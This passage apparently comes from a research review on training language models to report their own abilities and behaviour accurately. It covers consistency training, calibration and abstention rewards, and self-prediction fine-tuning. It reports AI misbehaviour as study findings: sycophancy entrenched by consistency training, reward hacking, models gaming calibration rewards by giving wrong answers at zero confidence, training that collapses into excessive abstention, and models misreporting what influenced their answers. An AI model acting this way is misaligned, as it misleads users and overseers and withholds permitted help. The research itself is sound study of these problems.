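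The second experiment was not pre-registered and used one small model and one training run, so its promising result needs replication. The model also stated its confidence after answering, so the result doesn't show that it could predict its success before answering.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training on paired prompts directly trains a model to ignore wording, which KnowRL doesn't do because it compares judgements of a task under the same prompt. Chua and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to reduce biases such as sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested it on larger models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

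Each pair consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which adds something that should not affect the answer. For sycophancy, the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt is the same question with a user's preference for a wrong option. The model first answers the clean prompt with its original weights. Fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response $y$ to the wrapped prompt $x_w$, by minimising

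$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_w)$$

BCT stands for bias-augmented consistency training. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's activations instead of its words. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $x_c$ for the clean prompt, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_w)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_c)\big\|^2$$

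where $h$ is the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompts that are the same in both.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
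| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points, and Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, by much less. Accuracy on the unmodified questions changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Training on the model's own answers seems to matter, since Gemini's accuracy on unmodified questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent when Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

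The targets come from the original weights, so they stay fixed while the model changes. This makes it harder for the model to drift into giving one answer to everything. But the method assumes that the response to the clean prompt is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it isn't, the method can make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, showed this with models they had deliberately trained to be sycophantic. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but its effect varied too much between runs to be statistically clear. These models often endorsed wrong answers even on clean prompts, so training on their own responses made them endorse wrong answers more consistently. The same methods cut reward hacking by about 50 points, perhaps because the models hacked rewards in many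 different ways, while their sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern.

If a model regularly overclaims an ability, its overclaiming may be as stable as that sycophancy. Ordinary assistants may be less vulnerable than these results suggest. Across several forms of consistency training, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in models built from Llama's base versions but hardly changed in models built from its instruction-tuned versions.

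### Applying paired prompts to questions about ability

No published study appears to use paired prompts to make a model's reports of its abilities consistent. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists sycophancy, jailbreaks and persona drift as the existing applications.

The work on personas comes closest, because it concerns what a model says about itself. When a prompt contains many facts about a historical figure's life, a model may start to answer as that person. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to answer questions with those facts in the prompt the way it did without them. The persona prompts in training all concerned Hitler, yet after BCT the model no longer took on any of the 44 identities in the test, 43 of which had not appeared in that training. Training on paired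 prompts can therefore stabilise a model's account of who it is, at least against this kind of pressure.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for extending consistency training to many kinds of self-description. They propose adding a consistency score to the usual training objective, because a model trained on consistency alone could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious. They also note that a model can't check its own calibration without outside information about which answers are correct.

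Choosing the clean prompt would be the main difficulty with ability reports. For sycophancy, the question without the user's opinion is the obvious choice. But "Can you do this task?" and "Is this task within your abilities?" are equally neutral. If a model says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, training on the first answer will make it say "yes" to both, whether or not it can do the task. Developers could choose the wording whose answers best predict success, but they would have to run the tasks to find it. They should also reword only the question about the task, because rewording the task itself can change whether the model succeeds.

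## Rewarding calibrated confidence and admitted ignorance

Agreement between answers doesn't show which are true, so other training methods check answers against a key and base the reward on the result. The simplest version, common in training reasoning models, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that says "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a model that guesses wrong, so guessing can only help. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so the model loses no reward by claiming certainty.

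### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace many plausible false statements to this kind of grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their argument starts with pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would do badly at pretraining's goal of matching the text.

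Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers try to do well on mostly discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a model that admits ignorance scores below an otherwise identical one that guesses. Their argument is about incentives, and they didn't train any models to test it.

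Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At $t=0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that penalty would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model with an 80 percent chance of being right expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer. With a 60 percent chance it expects $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ and should say it doesn't know. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

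"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that established benchmarks adopt this scoring, because adding a few tests for false statements would have little effect while many others reward guessing. Testers can also use the scoring to check a model's self-knowledge without asking for a percentage, by raising the confidence threshold $t$ and seeing whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right.

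### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward so that the stated confidence counts too. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

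The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, $c^2=c$, and the reward simplifies to $2cq-q^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$2pq-q^2=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The average score is highest when $q=p$, where it is $p^2$. At $p=0.6$, stating 60 percent confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100 percent scores $0.36-0.16=0.20$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

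The reward is closely related to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above the threshold $t$. If we multiply its score by $1-t$, so that no penalty exceeds 1, it gets $c-t$ for answering and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over all thresholds and doubling it gives

$$2\int_0^q(c-t)\,dt=2cq-q^2$$

which is the RLCR reward. RLCR in effect trains the model for every threshold at once.

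The reward needs a term for correctness. With only the Brier penalty, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the same failure. Its Brier-only model had a calibration error of 0.009 but was right only 0.55 percent of the time.

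Some other penalties also create this problem, even when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model's expected reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard question. On a small prediction task with five options, a model that Damani and colleagues trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This did not happen on ordinary trivia questions, so the flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

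### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of questions. The first set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. The second set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

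They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning using the right-or-wrong reward. They also paired the ordinary model with a classifier, a second network of the same size trained to predict whether the model's answers were right. In the table, "familiar" means the kind of question used in training, and "new" is an average over five or six other datasets.

| Training questions | Method | Accuracy (familiar / new) | Calibration error (familiar / new) | AUROC (familiar / new) |
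|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary + classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56.1% / 47.8% | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Maths | Ordinary | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
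| Maths | Ordinary + classifier | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy on familiar questions. The classifier was better than RLCR at separating right from wrong maths answers but worse on new kinds of question, and it requires running a second large model.

Damani and colleagues write in their abstract that "ordinary RL hurts calibration", but their table supports this only for new questions. On HotpotQA itself, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that claims 100 percent confidence every time and is right 63 percent of the time has an error of exactly 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. They did find that nearly all of the RL-trained model's confidence ratings were between 90 and 100 percent.

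If the base model's calibration errors were all due to overconfidence, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 93 percent on both familiar and new questions. Ordinary training then raised confidence to nearly 100 percent on both. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, more than confidence did, but hardly changed on the other datasets. The same calculation for two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, gives smaller rises in confidence of about 3 to 4 points. On new questions, calibration error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2 and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3. So ordinary training made only Qwen2.5 clearly more overconfident on new questions.

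RLCR models also write an analysis of what might be wrong with their answer before rating it, which could explain some of their advantage. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis only cut its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR by also using the confidence the model states while reasoning.

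### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A model can learn to abstain, or decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, instead of giving a percentage. Early methods taught this by fine-tuning models on examples. R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers with the answer key, then added "I am sure" to the training examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong. In *Alignment for Honesty*, from the same year, Yang, Chern and colleagues trained models to decline questions they couldn't answer. To measure over-caution, they took the questions the original model could answer and calculated the share that the trained model refused. The labels in this approach describe the model before training, so they may no longer fit it afterwards.

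Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current responses. Usually a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Someone who needs 90 percent reliability therefore needs a different model from someone who accepts 50 percent.

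A single model could serve both if it followed a target given in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. Wu and colleagues tried to train one by varying the target and the penalty together, but their model made about as many errors at every target. He and colleagues blame the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ an "advantage" of

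$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose that four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain. A wrong answer gets −1 with a target of 50 percent and −9 with a target of 90 percent, but in both cases the advantages are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. The advantages depend on the target only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

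They removed the division. That exposed training to the very large penalties at high targets, so they multiplied all rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the penalties without changing the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Their version of Wu and colleagues' method showed almost no change. One model can therefore adjust how cautious it is when instructed, although its accuracy fell short of the 90 percent target.

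### What abstention costs

Accuracy on answered questions doesn't show how many useful answers a cautious model withholds. We can estimate this for He and colleagues' model by multiplying its answer rate by its accuracy. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Target in the prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
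| 10% | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| 90% | 41% | 10% | 49% |

Raising the target removed about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and about 14 right ones. That is worthwhile if a mistake does much more harm than a missing answer, as it might in medicine, but not if the user can easily check each answer. The scoring rule for a 90 percent target subtracts 9 points for each error. Under this rule, the model loses almost half a point per question on average, while a model that never answered would score 0. The average may hide large differences between the benchmarks, which range from school maths to obscure facts, and the model may meet its target on the easier ones.

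Abstaining loses more correct answers when a model underestimates what it knows. In the FinDendro test, GPT-5 would have lost about half of its correct answers if it had abstained whenever it said it didn't know.

Training can also make a model abstain far too often. When every response in a GRPO group abstains, they all earn 0 and every advantage is 0, so the update doesn't encourage the model to try the question again, even if it could now answer it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. It suggests a fix close to RLCR, where the model always answers and expresses doubt through its confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions*, Qwen3 4B trained with the Brier-only reward abstained on 93 percent of the questions classed as easy.

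*CalibraRL* (2026) combines abstention with a Brier penalty in a system that answers from retrieved documents. A wrong answer always scores −1 or lower, so a model can't gain from one by assigning it low confidence.

### Whether the gains extend to claims about ability

All of this training uses single questions, and in RLCR the model rates its confidence after answering. A user who asks "Can you solve problems like this?" wants a forecast about many tasks the model hasn't attempted. Damani and colleagues didn't test such forecasts, but their results give some indirect evidence about how far the gains might carry over to them.

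The ability to tell good answers from bad ones transferred better than calibration did. When the HotpotQA-trained model moved to new datasets, its AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. It seems to have learned general signs of an unreliable answer, but not how often it succeeds on unfamiliar kinds of question, and a claim about ability depends on that success rate. The maths-trained model got worse on both measures. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such skills are general or task-specific.

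Training a model to express doubt in one way also only partly improves how it expresses doubt in another. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it never to abstain and asked for percentages. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training and 0.69 for RLCR, and its calibration error was still 0.31. Those rewards teach a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50 percent, which is much less than a full range of probabilities. Training on percentages may likewise only slightly improve yes-or-no statements such as "I can do that".

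Damani and colleagues also tested whether the RLCR model's confidence was consistent. When they kept an answer fixed and had the model analyse it repeatedly, its confidence usually varied little. They also checked whether the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers in different runs. If it answers "Paris" with 70 percent confidence in one run and "Lyon" with 60 percent in another, the total of 130 percent is too high, because at most one answer is right. The totals stayed close to 100 percent on HotpotQA but exceeded it on new datasets, though by less than after ordinary training. None of these tests reworded the request for a confidence rating.

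Kale and Dhami treat self-knowledge as a separate problem from estimating uncertainty, because a well-calibrated model can still contradict itself. But the two problems come together if the estimates are accurate for each task. Let $p$ be the model's measured success rate on a task, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be its forecasts under two wordings of the question about that task. Averaging over tasks,

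$$\sqrt{\overline{(q_A-q_B)^2}}\;\leq\;\sqrt{\overline{(q_A-p)^2}}+\sqrt{\overline{(q_B-p)^2}}$$

If a model's forecasts under two wordings of the same question are each typically off by 10 percentage points, they will typically differ from each other by at most 20. The Brier score penalises these errors, so a reward based on it should make forecasts more consistent as they become more accurate, provided the training covers both wordings. Yes-or-no answers could still flip between wordings on tasks where the forecast is near the cutoff between yes and no.

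A model can also be consistently wrong, which is a reason to reward accurate forecasts rather than agreement alone when developers can check the results. To compare the two methods directly, developers could train one copy of a model with KnowRL and another with RLCR, ask both for forecasts in several wordings, and then have them attempt the tasks. Kale and Dhami did not measure calibration, and Damani and colleagues did not ask for feasibility judgements, so neither study shows which method gives the more stable account of a model's abilities.

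## Training a model on its own measured behaviour

Developers can run a model, record what it does, and train it to give the recorded result when they ask about its behaviour. This provides training targets for the many self-reports that an answer key alone can't check, such as whether the model would change its answer after a small edit to the question. Developers can also use this method to train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, by recording whether its answer was right.

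### Learning to predict one's own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of training. One of their examples runs as follows:

1. The model receives an ordinary prompt, a list of countries to continue ("Laos, Peru, Fiji"), and replies "Togo".
2. A program extracts a property of the reply, in this case its second letter, "o".
3. The program wraps the prompt in a question about the model: if someone asked you this, what would be the second character of your response?
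4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "o".

The question asks for a property of the reply because a model could reproduce the whole reply by ignoring the words "if someone asked you". Each model trained on 30,000 examples and had to answer without writing its reasoning. On datasets left out of training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4 to 48.5 percent. Before training, both were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer.

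Some of that gain could come from learning which second letters are common in such replies. To check, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Llama's record, with as many examples as Llama had seen. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's replies with 31.8 percent accuracy, 17 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When Llama was trained on GPT-4o's record, it predicted GPT-4o's replies with 36.6 percent accuracy, compared with 49.4 percent for GPT-4o itself. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

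The self-predictions also reflected the model's probabilities for different replies, although the training examples contained only its most likely reply to each prompt. For example, a model that names "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent should predict "a" as its second letter 70 percent of the time. On a test with animal names, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training across models cut it only to 21.3.

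Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its reply in earlier layers and identifying the property it was asked about in later ones. If so, its predictions should change along with its behaviour. To test this, they fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the data. On new prompts where this changed GPT-4o's replies, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent.

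Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. A model can't work out a whole story in one forward pass, and trained models predicted the length of their reply or the name of a story's main character no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The advantage over other models also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted its own sycophantic answers with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted them with 76.5 percent accuracy. Predicting whether a programming job will succeed seems more like these cases than like predicting a second letter.

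### Reporting reasons and internal computations

Predicting a reply doesn't explain it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how they weigh the features of a choice. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as flats that differed in floor area, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each attribute $i$ had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character picked the option $o$ with the higher total

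$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then estimated the weights each model used from another 50 choices per character, and asked the model in separate conversations to report its weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The weights the models reported before they learned these choices correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat does not explain the result.

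Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in its weights, up from 29 percent. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models, so the models probably learned more than how to use the rating scale. Still, a different model trained on the same 5,000 choices could presumably report the same weights, so the improvement isn't evidence of privileged access.

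Training a model to report its internal computations requires data from inside the network. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability tools to estimate what a feature represents, how activations affect the result, and which input tokens influenced an output, then trained models to state these findings in words. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for models to explain some new cases. A model usually explained its own computations better than a different model trained for the same job, even when the other model was much more capable. Developers must know a model's true method before they can reward a correct description of it, and this approach makes that easier, although any errors in the tools carry over into the training labels.

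### A benchmark with nine kinds of question

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) combined nine kinds of question about a model's behaviour into one benchmark. One example starts from a school maths problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. The researchers added a false note to the problem: "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb."

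With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 3. When asked whether the note would change their answers, all three models said no, because they would rely on the stated relationship. This prediction was right only for Opus. All three models described what a careful solver should do, which happened to match what Opus did.

Opus made a similar mistake about what had influenced its answer. In a puzzle whose answer was 1 hour, an extra instruction told it to give a smaller number than it had calculated. Opus ignored this instruction in all five runs, but later said it had affected the answer more than any other part of the prompt. The request for an answer in hours had a far larger effect, because without it Opus usually answered 60.

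If edits change a model's answer only 5 percent of the time, a model that always says "no change" scores 95 percent, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which gives the same answer to every question. With $s$ for the model's score and $b$ for the dummy's,

$$\text{skill}=s-b$$

The dummy gives the most common answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. When the answer is a number, it gives the average. If the model reports $r$ and the measured value is $g$, the score is one minus the average squared error, so

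$$\text{skill}=\big(1-\overline{(r-g)^2}\big)-\big(1-\text{Var}(g)\big)=\text{Var}(g)-\overline{(r-g)^2}$$

When the answer is a number between 0 and 1, even a perfect self-report can't reach a skill above 0.25, because that is the largest variance such numbers can have. The maximum is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and two thirds for a choice among three. Only the two tasks with free-text answers, where the dummy scores zero, allow a skill of 1. The highest possible average over the nine tasks is therefore about 0.54, although the scale nominally runs to 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 18 models tested, at 0.147.

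Paraphrasing the question hardly changed the scores. Across six frontier models and five tasks, the average raw score fell from 0.809 to 0.800, though individual answers could have flipped without changing the average much.

### Turning behaviour into training data

To train models, Zeng and colleagues needed many prompts with edits that did or didn't change the answer. They took prompts from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four that the benchmark uses, and ran a loop for each model they wanted to train:

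1. A helper model splits a prompt into parts and proposes an edit, which it expects either to change the target model's answer or to leave it alone.
2. The target model answers the original and the edited prompt.
3. If the result is the intended one, it becomes the label. If not, the helper sees what happened and revises the edit.
4. The researchers discard the prompt if revision keeps failing.

The helper often guessed wrong about what would change the target's answer, so the check in step 2 matters. The researchers then balanced the labels, because a model could otherwise get most of the reward by always predicting "no change". For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting split was 42.5 to 57.5 percent, with between 1,088 and 1,275 examples for each kind of question.

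The reward is 0.5 for a reply in the requested format plus up to 1 for a correct self-report. For numerical answers, the squared error is subtracted from the reward, as in the Brier score.

### What reinforcement learning gained

The table gives the skill of three models before and after reinforcement learning on all question types together. The last row is the average excluding the two free-text tasks, calculated from the published scores.

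| Question to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | −0.06 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
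| How likely are you to be right? | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
| How confident were you earlier? | −0.26 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.06 | −0.22 → −0.03 |
| How likely is your output to have this feature? | −0.12 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 | −0.10 → −0.04 |
| What will you write? (free text) | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer (free text) | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
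| Average of all nine | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |
| Average without free text | −0.10 → 0.00 | −0.01 → 0.00 | −0.03 → 0.00 |

All three averages rose, but the two free-text tasks account for all of the skill that remains above zero. Those tasks need little self-knowledge, because a model can predict its answer to a maths problem by solving it and can change its answer by changing the question. In one training example, GPT-OSS replaced a question about a society's first exhibition with one about its second. On the other seven tasks, the trained models are on average no better than a dummy that always gives the same answer. Training removed errors that had made them worse than the dummy, and they are now slightly better than it at picking the most disruptive of three edits.

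The results on forecasting success are mixed, and they come from an unusual version of the task. For the maths and bias questions, the benchmark shows the model the correct answer, then asks how likely the model is to give that answer. A user who asks whether a model can do something doesn't have the correct answer to show it.

Part of the improvement was just better formatting, since an unreadable reply gets the worst possible score. If a share $p$ of replies is readable and those replies have average quality $q$, the score is $pq$. Its change can be split into

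$$p_1q_1-p_0q_0=\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}(q_1-q_0)+\frac{q_0+q_1}{2}(p_1-p_0)$$

where 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. The first term is the gain from better self-reports. Suppose readable replies rise from 80 to 95 percent and their quality from 0.70 to 0.74. The score rises by 0.143, of which better reports contribute only 0.035, about a quarter. In the real runs, better reports contributed 88 percent of the gain for Qwen, 45 percent for Llama and 38 percent for GPT-OSS. Qwen's gain was also by far the smallest.

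The training also lowered some models' scores on the general exam MMLU-Pro. Qwen fell from 74.3 to 69.7 percent and GPT-OSS from 73.6 to 68.5 percent, though Llama improved by 2.6 points. Zeng and colleagues say this is not catastrophic forgetting, which is fair, but about five points is a lot to give up for the gains in the table.

They also repeated the two-model comparison from *Looking Inward*. When Qwen and GPT-OSS trained on each other's records, each still predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own, against 0.085 for Qwen. But Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The difference from the earlier study may come from the questions. Whether an edit changes the solution to a maths problem depends on a long reply, much like the sycophancy test,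 where GPT-4o predicted Llama as well as Llama did.

### Why fine-tuning on examples did not transfer

Binder et al. and Plunkett et al. both fine-tuned models on examples, and this worked when the test questions had the same form as the training questions. To test what happens when the forms differ, Zeng et al. trained models only to estimate how likely an edit is to change the answer, then ran the whole benchmark.

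| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | 0.108 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | 0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.070 | 0.129 |

The fine-tuned Llama learned to answer the kind of question it was trained on, reaching an AUROC of 0.73 on new examples, slightly better than the 0.70 from reinforcement learning. But it often produced gibberish on other kinds of question.

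Fine-tuning probably damaged the model's other skills more than reinforcement learning did because it raises the probability of every token in the stored examples. These examples all had the same layout: what the model would say without the edit, what it would say with it, and a probability. A model that has learned to write this layout may lose the ability to produce a single letter or a rewritten prompt. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, so it can stay closer to how the model already writes. The settings may also have contributed, because the paper lists a learning rate for fine-tuning ten times the one for reinforcement learning, and larger steps do more damage to other skills.

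Transfer after reinforcement learning varied by model. Training on any single kind of question raised the benchmark average for Llama and GPT-OSS, but only about half of these runs raised it for Qwen. Training only on long conversations, where the model had to predict how a judge would rate its conduct after an edit, helped Llama and GPT-OSS but hurt Qwen.

### The moving target

Training a model on a record of its behaviour changes its weights, which can change the behaviour itself. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind, so they trained GPT-4o on the replies Llama gave after its own training. Blandfort and Pawar measured the shift in four models.

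The researchers recorded models' tendency to say yes. They asked models about many kinds of behaviour and measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when "Yes" was the endorsing answer than when "No" was. They chose this gap because it varies a lot between models. They then trained each model to predict, from several example questions, how often it would answer yes to similar ones, using its measured rate as the label. The table shows how well the model's predictions of the gap correlated with its behaviour on 40 categories left out of training.

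| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Let $b_0$ be the gap before training and $b_1$ the gap afterwards. A model that learned its record perfectly would report $b_0$ and be wrong by $|b_1-b_0|$, which for Llama would be 27 percentage points on average. Training again on the new behaviour may move it once more. The aim is a fixed point, where another round of

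$$M_{n+1}=\text{finetune}\big(M_0,\ \text{behaviour}(M_n)\big)$$

leaves the behaviour unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, and Gemma came close.

The paper says that the trained Llama partly describes the model it was before training, but in the paper's own figures, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Of the four models, only Qwen's predictions clearly fit the old behaviour better. The drift is well supported, but the evidence that models keep describing their old behaviour comes mainly from Qwen.

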